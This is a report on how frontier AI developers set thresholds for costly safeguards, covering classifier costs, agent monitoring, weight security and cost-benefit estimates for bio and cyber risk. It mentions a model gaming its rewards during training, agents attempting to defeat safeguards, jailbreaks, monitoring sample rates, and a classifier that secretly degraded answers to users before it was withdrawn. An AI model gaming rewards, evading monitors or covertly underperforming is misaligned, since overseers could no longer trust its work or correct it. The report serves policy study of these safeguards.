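# When AI labs would judge a model too dangerous to train or deploy without costly safeguards

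## What is being decided, and what do the safeguards cost?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have published a safety framework, in which the company names the dangers it takes most seriously, sets thresholds for how close a model may come to them before it needs extra protection, and describes that protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, which now uses two thresholds, High and Critical.

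Some safeguards take almost no money or effort, and companies need little persuading to adopt them. The hard decisions concern costly safeguards, which take a noticeable share of computing power, tie up staff, make the model less useful or keep it off the market for weeks or months. If a company sets a low threshold for using them, it will often accept these burdens, sometimes for no benefit, while a high threshold avoids them but leaves other people to carry most of the risk. The best threshold depends a good deal on how large the burdens are. In 2025 and 2026, companies published usable numbers for some of these safeguards but only hinted at the figures for others.

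### The points at which a developer can act

Training a model starts with pretraining, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can then run the model, which engineers call inference.

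A developer's first chance to act is before a training run starts. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned RL run was on hold while it trained at smaller scale and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. Holding off at this stage wastes no compute and leaves no dangerous weights for anyone to steal. But this is also when the developer knows least, because it has to guess the model's abilities from those of smaller models.

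A developer can pause a training run or discard part of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. Staff saw that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards, so they discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own employees start to use the model. Even without a release, thieves can steal the model, it can do damage on the company's own systems, and it can speed up the building of its successor. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage because they can't see it happen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described one such internal model, apparently more powerful than anything Anthropic sells, which the company does not plan to release. OpenAI acted at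 this stage in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability, meaning it cannot show with enough confidence that the model lacks it, may have to add safeguards as if the model had it.

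A developer can offer a model to everyone, to everyone with filters, to a few vetted customers, or to nobody. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models, which discloses safety tests, describes releasing the same weights in two of these ways. Claude Mythos 5 goes to a small group of trusted partners with certain safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 goes to the public with extra safeguards.

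After release, a company that runs the model on its own computers can still tighten or loosen the filters, cut off users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights for download cannot withdraw the model once others have copied them.

### Which dangers, and what kind of threshold

The frameworks address very large-scale harm, and four dangers recur in them. The first and most familiar is that a model might give an untrained person the help they need to make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic separates known weapons, which it labels CB-1, from novel ones, CB-2. The second is cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws at a speed and scale no human team could match. The third is loss of control. It begins with misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, and becomes a catastrophe if the model has enough ability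 and access that people cannot stop it. The fourth is runaway automation of AI research. If models do most of the work of building better models, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test or secure the models.

These dangers overlap. A model that can break into computers is useful to a criminal and is also better at escaping its developer's test environment. The companies also categorize the dangers differently. OpenAI's framework has a separate threshold for cyberattack, but Anthropic's RSP does not. Yet *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, points out that cyber capability changed Anthropic's latest assessment of its own risks more than anything else did.

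*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes four kinds of threshold a company can use to decide when a model is too dangerous to train or deploy without safeguards. A capability threshold specifies something the model can do. The brief's example is giving clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a size of harm, as when aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The other two kinds matter less in practice. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, and the Forum recommends them only as a first filter, since better algorithms can make a small model dangerous. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from an intolerable result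 and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to it.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds because companies can test a model's capabilities now, whereas a credible estimate of the chance of a pandemic requires data on past failures that nobody has. Aviation, by contrast, has well-understood failure modes and a long record of failures.

Capability thresholds are convenient, but they don't account for how a model is secured or who can use it. A model with a given ability poses a different level of risk behind strong security with fifty trusted users than it does as a free download. Someone still has to judge that the ability is too dangerous without protection in particular conditions, and stating the threshold as a capability leaves that judgement about risk implicit.

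### Filters against misuse

Misuse classifiers have the best-documented costs of any safeguard. A misuse classifier is a second, usually smaller AI system that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. Labs use classifiers because people find jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the model's training to refuse. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field and effectively give the user a model with no safeguards.

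Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first full system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. In tests of an early prototype, 405 invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for a commercial product. The improved version blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the cost of inference and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly nineteen conversations in the sample of 5,000.

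A year later, the same company had cut the extra computation its classifiers needed to almost nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first describes a stronger system that needed more computation because a single classifier read each answer together with the question that prompted it. To reduce that computation, a probe now screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a full classifier for a second look. The probe is a very small detector that reuses computations the model already performs. The paper's comparison of the successive designs follows.

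| System | Compute overhead (earlier system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

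The 3.5 in the first column is a percentage of the old system's overhead, so if the old system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds a little under 1%. That agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports roughly 1% extra compute. The company also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This is a fair comparison of two published figures, but it is favorable to the new system. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third.

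For a narrow target such as instructions for known weapons, the classifier hardly counts as a costly safeguard any more. False refusals become a bigger problem when the classifier has to block a wider range of topics. Sharma and colleagues had already seen a false refusal rate of about 1.74% when they applied their improved method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, instead of to chemical weapons alone. The problem was much larger with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Legitimate and dangerous work look alike in this field. To make a live vaccine, for example, a laboratory has to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. When a classifier flags a query, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

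Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran with no fallback. In up to one session in twenty, then, a filter for biology or something else switched the user to the weaker model. This figure counts sessions rather than single queries, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, but the gap is large enough to show that the burden on users comes from the breadth of the filters. In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger them, and the company concedes that professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet use the model for their work, which removes nearly all of the product's value for those customers.

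### Watching the model itself

Classifiers of this kind guard against misuse by users. A developer worried about misalignment has to monitor the model itself, especially when it works as an agent, meaning a system that takes long sequences of actions with tools, runs code and may have internet access.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave a far higher figure, estimating that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, with wide variation between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word-fragments a model reads and writes) and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These check the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless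 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at or above the level of one it calls Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools.

Monitoring that uses a fifth as much compute as the work it covers is a serious burden for a company that never has enough compute, and the obvious way to reduce that burden is to monitor less. According to the commentary on Anthropic's Risk Report, in mid-2026 Anthropic checked all of one class of agent output, a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, and only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. About 50 cases a week reached human reviewers. Sampling like this can be good enough to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but it is much less effective at stopping a particular act. Anthropic acknowledged this on 31 August,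 after its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any classifier or monitor, so the safeguards above are only as effective as the security around the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, defines the five security levels usually used to measure that security. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary of the same title, and ranks attackers from opportunistic criminals up to well-funded state operations. A developer at Security Level 1 can keep out amateurs.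 Level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Level 5 should plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

No developer is near the top of that scale. Anthropic applies a set of security and misuse protections called ASL-3 to models that may help with chemical or biological weapons. These include two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the network. According to the commentary on the Risk Report, Anthropic designed these measures to protect against criminals, activists and corporate spies, excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders from their scope, and believes no other frontier developer can stop such attackers either.

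The time needed to reach Level 5 security is easier to state than the expense. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn Level 5 into requirements, lists 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because they require planning years ahead. A developer that started only after a model crossed a threshold would therefore have to hold the model back for years or run it under weaker protection. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach Level 5, which suggests that the job may be too big for one firm. When RAND extended the levels in July 2026 to cover research secrets as well as weights, it left each organisation to decide how much protection was worth buying.

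### Access, staff and time

Restricting access is the bluntest way to limit misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of organisations that would use it to secure their software. A public version followed in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The delay cost Anthropic a quarter's worth of general sales of its best product while it was preparing to sell shares. Customers also lose some privacy. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic will keep business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models that are at least as capable, to catch malicious activity.

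Safeguards also take staff time, which frameworks seldom mention. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated researchers out of training work, and stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. If the engineers were away for two to three months, they spent about 25 to 40 engineer-years on this work, not counting the researchers' time or the features that customers did not get. That spring, Anthropic also froze all changes to its RL environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty.

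Safeguards can delay a lab's work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company wrote that tightening security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. A developer can often avoid delay by accepting some other drawback. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it shipped a crude one that inconvenienced biologists. Both options might satisfy the same threshold on paper, but the crude filter shifted the burden from Anthropic to biologists.

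### A cost that users could not see

Anthropic also trained a classifier for Fable 5 to detect work on frontier AI development, such as the infrastructure for training large models. It feared that other developers would use the model to build powerful systems without matching protections. The other filters told users when a weaker model took over. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), this one would instead let Fable 5 keep answering with its effectiveness deliberately reduced, and the only notice was a paragraph in a 319-page system card. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

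Critics responded within hours of the launch on 9 June 2026, including some who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hobbling everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

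Anthropic changed the policy the next day, and a spokesperson apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that software developers who connect to the model directly would get a reason for the refusal. The change addressed Lambert's complaint but not Howard's, because the restriction itself stayed.

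Judged by overhead and refusal rates, the measures used for the other classifiers, this safeguard was a very small burden, and it affected less traffic than the weapons filter. But it also reduced trust, which those measures do not capture. A researcher who gets a poor answer from a model that may be holding back cannot tell whether the fault lies with the idea or the model, and that doubt extends to the other 99.97% of requests. Making the safeguard visible is more honest, but Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

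### A safeguard that was switched off

Every figure so far assumes that the safeguard is running, but Anthropic's was missing from its human feedback platforms for eleven months. In May 2025, the company began shipping models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers, did not have these classifiers until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors used checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic disclosed this in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the fullest account.

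The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no record to alert anyone. To find out what had happened, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message the contractors and staff had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the authorised attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

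Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take many long ones. This is plausible, but it rests on one model's ability to spot disguised requests, which skilled jailbreakers try to defeat, and people read fewer than a hundred of the transcripts. In its previous Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, the company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since revised that report's "very low" rating to "low" and wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

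## How much risk would justify costly safeguards?

A company that rates a danger "low" still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The usual test is whether a safeguard would, on average, prevent more harm than it costs. This gives a break-even probability of harm, above which the safeguard is worth buying. Nobody can measure all the inputs for frontier AI, but even rough values help explain why a company and the public can both do this calculation correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

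### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a model causes a given catastrophe over some period, such as a year, and L the size of the loss if it does. Without a safeguard, the expected loss is pL. A safeguard that costs C over the same period and removes a fraction r of the risk leaves an expected loss of (1 − r)pL, and someone has also paid C. The safeguard is worth adopting when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL,

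which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

For example, if a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the risk of a $10 trillion loss (r = 0.5), the break-even probability is $1 billion divided by $5 trillion, which is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Society gains from paying for the safeguard if the chance of the catastrophe is any higher.

A very small risk is enough to justify a cheap safeguard. A filter that costs $10 million and works equally well breaks even at a probability of one in 500,000, so approving it doesn't require a precise estimate of p. Each further safeguard, however, has less risk left to remove. If a second one also costs $1 billion and halves the remaining risk, it removes only a quarter of the original risk and breaks even at a probability of 0.04%.

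The sum should also cover every danger that the safeguard reduces. For example, better security around a model's weights protects against thieves who want the model for cyberattacks or for weapons. Companies mostly judge dangers one at a time, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' frameworks often have no rule for judging the total. A company that tolerates a 0.02% chance of each of four catastrophes might not notice that it has accepted a total risk of almost 0.08%.

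### Who bears the loss

The $10 trillion includes everyone's losses, but a self-interested company counts only its own. Its owners can lose only what they have invested, and a court cannot collect more in damages than the company has. Suppose the company would bear at most $50 billion of the loss. Its break-even probability is then $1 billion divided by $25 billion, or 4%, which is 200 times the social threshold. At any probability between 0.02% and 4%, the safeguard is worth its cost to society but not to the shareholders.

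That ratio is the total loss divided by the company's share of it, so it doesn't depend on the safeguard's price or quality. A company that stood to lose $1 trillion would break even at a risk of 0.2%, only ten times the break-even risk for society.

The gap also shrinks when the safeguard burdens people outside the company, because society's cost is then higher than the company's. If a delay costs the company $1 billion in sales and its customers another $4 billion in lost work, society breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, while the company still breaks even at 4%. The gap would close completely only if customers lost $199 billion. To defend the company's threshold consistently, someone would have to believe that a few months without the model would cost the world that much, or have another reason to let the company choose.

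Harms that fall on outsiders, which economists call externalities, are a standard argument for regulation. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Until regulators do, the researchers want companies to at least write down their own limits.

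### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats one loss of $10 trillion as no worse than a thousand separate losses of $10 billion. But a society can recover from the smaller losses one by one, with help from unaffected places, and it may never recover from the large one. Some regulators allow for this. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the maximum allowed probability of an accident that kills 100 people is a hundred times lower than for one that kills ten, although the death toll is only ten times higher. An AI developer could do something similar by multiplying L by a penalty for irreversible harm. With a penalty of ten, the threshold in the example falls to 0.002%. This approach stops working for human extinction. If L has no upper limit, the rule would justify any safeguard at any price, however small the risk, and no developer could operate that way.

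The value of p is also uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm. The rule can still be used despite some disagreement, by averaging the possible values of p, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that p is one in 100. The average is about 0.1%, five times the break-even level, so the company should buy the safeguard even though it thinks the money will probably be wasted. When the possible loss is huge, uncertainty about p is usually a reason for more protection.

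The 10% is a guess, and the answer depends on it. People can justify or reject a safeguard by adjusting the estimate to suit their preference. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under this much uncertainty. They describe an alternative used in climate planning, called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. Hardly anyone has tried it on frontier AI. A simpler remedy is a safety margin, which means acting well before the estimated risk reaches the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

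Delaying a model causes losses that don't appear in a company's accounts. If a model would speed up drug discovery, three months of delay postpones about three months of that benefit. Most people will receive it later, but patients who die in the meantime never will. These lost benefits belong in C, although they are hard to price. To estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, maritime regulators once looked at aviation, an industry with good statistics, and used company revenue as a measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

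The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A farmer who has never used a chatbot could die in an epidemic that one helped to start, without having been asked to accept that risk. In some fields, one test of whether a risk is acceptable is whether the people exposed to it consent. Billions of people can't consent individually, so the nearest substitute is a public decision. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, concludes that the final decision on trading risks against benefits requires public debate and input from many groups, but in practice companies make that decision every time they release a model.

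Finally, the rule covers only two choices, buying the safeguard now or going without, but a developer can often wait and find out more. Suppose that, for the $1 billion safeguard, there is a 10% chance that p is 0.1% and a 90% chance that the danger doesn't exist. The average, 0.01%, is below break-even, so under the rule the company would go ahead without the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Now suppose a test could show for certain whether the danger exists. If it did, the company would buy the safeguard and face a total expected cost of $6 billion ($1 billion for the safeguard plus $5 billion of remaining expected loss). If it didn't, the company would pay nothing. The average cost falls to $600 million, so it would be worth spending up to $400 million on the test, including the cost of any delay.

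Real tests are less reliable than that, so they are worth less. But the calculation helps explain why a developer might sensibly hold back a training run or a release on evidence too weak to justify a permanent restriction. It can release the model later if the tests go well, but it can't recall the weights if it publishes them first and the tests then go badly.

### Limits in other dangerous industries

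Some regulators of industries that can kill members of the public have set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues collected the following limits.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
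| British transport of dangerous substances | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident killing 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

In Britain, an operator whose risk lies between the two levels must reduce it to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. ALARP is stricter than the break-even rule, which lets the operator stop as soon as cost exceeds benefit. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean three times the benefit, the operator would have to buy the $1 billion safeguard at a probability of about 0.007% instead of 0.02%. Critics say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and discourages innovation.

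The limits in the table vary so widely that a lab should be wary of picking one and applying it to AI. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the probability that the Swiss accept is 100,000 times lower than the one the British accept. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Particular societies settled on these limits for particular activities, and a lab could choose the most convenient one and still truthfully say that it had followed a precedent.

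The units don't transfer well either. A model has no equivalent of the flight-hour. Its developer decides once to release it, and millions of people then use it for purposes nobody listed. US nuclear regulators count the risk of death to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles, but harm from a model could occur anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit a company's yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon could take several years to develop and so fall outside that period.

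A more basic difference is that aviation limits of this kind deal mainly with accidents, whereas someone who wants to misuse a model will look for whatever its developer failed to test. The chance that misuse succeeds can therefore rise overnight if one person finds a jailbreak and posts it.

Part of the comparison does hold, because nothing about the technology requires an AI company to set its own risk limit and judge whether it has met it. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophe, and the manufacturer has to show that its aircraft meets it. In frontier AI, the same company usually sets the limit, estimates the risk and decides whether the estimate is good enough.

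### Using risk limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose two uses for risk thresholds. In the direct use, a company estimates the risk of a planned training run or release and compares it with a limit it chose beforehand. The limit might be a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use the system to cause a given amount of damage. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. It might also have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to refuse permission.

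In the indirect use, the company applies the risk limit earlier, when it writes its capability thresholds. It chooses the limit, then builds a risk model that sets out the steps from an ability to a harm, such as from laboratory advice to a finished weapon to an outbreak. It uses this model to work out how capable an AI system could become before the risk passed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. After that, staff only have to test for the capability.

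The advantage of both methods is that the company has to say what it is trying to prevent and how often it will tolerate it. It can express cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, and notice if it is spending far more to prevent a death from one than from the other. Committing in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after a disappointing test result, that the risk was acceptable all along. And a regulator that sets a limit on risk doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

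Risk limits can loosen a policy as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to mass harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a model that few attackers could reach or that society could easily defend against.

The main argument against the proposal is the lack of data, which is also what led companies to prefer capability thresholds. The existing knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to attack. Choosing a limit also forces someone to put a value on a human life and decide how much to care about future generations. Supporters reply that companies already make these choices whenever they release a model, without writing them down.

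A harder problem is that a company with a fixed limit has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. It may be tempted to work backwards from the result it wants when making the estimate instead of when setting the limit, and outsiders find that harder to spot. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and splitting the work so that nobody can control the final estimate. One person would estimate the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker releases it. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

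For these reasons, the three researchers recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They suggest that companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds day to day. This is sensible while risk estimates are weak, but it also leaves a company free to disregard an inconvenient estimate. A rule that the company must publish both the estimate and its reasons for overriding it would limit that freedom considerably.

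### Estimates for biological attacks

Since that proposal, researchers have tried to estimate the missing numbers. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they were asked to suppose that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

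The same experts expected models to reach that virology standard only after 2030. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), later testing found that AI had already reached it, so at least part of the researchers' hypothetical described existing models. The experts' mistaken forecast is also a reason for caution about the 1.5%, since people who misjudged how fast AI was improving may have overestimated or underestimated its effects.

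Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model of a narrower danger, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. It multiplies six quantities:

- how many people there are with a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- what share would try in a given year
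- how likely a release is to become an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti took values for these from past cases, comparable events, forecasting surveys and interviews. He then supposed that AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The number of people who could make such a virus and get past these obstacles would rise from 89,000 to 981,000, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life. These figures assume that nobody adds safeguards. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

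| Who estimated | Event | Annual risk before the new AI abilities | Annual risk with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same as Righetti | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

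The central estimates are surprisingly close, at increases of 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, although they are for different events. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Righetti's reviewers could see his analysis and he had drawn on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The ranges are more informative than the central estimates. Righetti's own range for the annual risk with AI help is 0.15% to 13%, so two honest people could use his model and reach estimates that differ almost a hundredfold. Much of the uncertainty is about how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic and how bad the worst epidemics could be. Experts also split into two camps on whether anyone yet knows of a virus that would start an epidemic.

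At $8.75 million per life, the 100,000 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's figures amount to $875 billion, so under the break-even rule a $1 billion safeguard that halves the added risk is worth its cost once that risk reaches 0.23%. The experts estimated an increase of 1.2 percentage points, which is five times that threshold but less than a third of the 4% at which a company with $50 billion at stake would pay for the safeguard. On these numbers, the safeguard is worthwhile for the public but not for shareholders. However, the estimate covers language models in general, so any one company could argue that its own contribution is smaller.

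Righetti's $100 billion estimate suggests that halving the added risk would be worth up to $50 billion a year, far more than the known cost of filtering requests about biological weapons. Even that may be too low, because his headline death tolls are medians, the middle results of his simulations. The break-even rule uses the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, a common lopsided curve, his published ranges imply an average about four times the median.

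Skeptics can fairly reply that Righetti's estimate is itself a guess, since it comes from multiplying six guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence on AI and biological weapons as limited and contested, and noted that developers had added safeguards anyway. But a filter that adds around 1% to computing costs would pass the test even if Righetti's estimate were ten times too high. The dispute about his numbers matters for more expensive choices, such as blocking most biology questions for months or withholding a model.

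### Estimates for cyberattacks

The risk from cyberattacks should be easier to estimate, since criminals carry them out every day. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. It links these estimates to benchmarks, so they change more for a model that can solve harder hacking tasks.

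In a Delphi study of one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. The full set of scenarios needed thousands of estimates, too many to ask of busy people, so the researchers had an AI model play five different experts for the rest. They then ran simulations that drew values from each expert's range, so that the result reflected the uncertainty in the estimates.

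AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers could compare human experts with simulated ones in the ransomware scenario, where the humans predicted a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates also implied that AI would slightly reduce the damage from state espionage, partly because they predicted that the tools would hinder skilled attackers and partly because their ranges were narrower than those in the original data. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact numbers for decisions. The results describe AI systems from 2025, when the best score on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, was 55%. By mid-2026 models were scoring about 93%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes the newest ones.

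Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar method to put different companies' cyber thresholds on one scale. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That is a much better starting point than the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, because most victims never report. They then estimated how many more attacks there would be, and how many more would succeed, if everyone had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They compared the resulting harm with $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53.

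To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open public access would give them, so r in the break-even rule would have to be at least 98.5%. The same figure implies that unrestricted public access would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year, or $13 billion to $134 billion if only the cybercrime estimate varies. At the central figure, keeping such a model from the public for three months would avoid about $17 billion of expected harm, provided that attackers could get nothing as good elsewhere. The developer would lose the sales, while most of the benefit would go to people who never learned they had been spared an attack.

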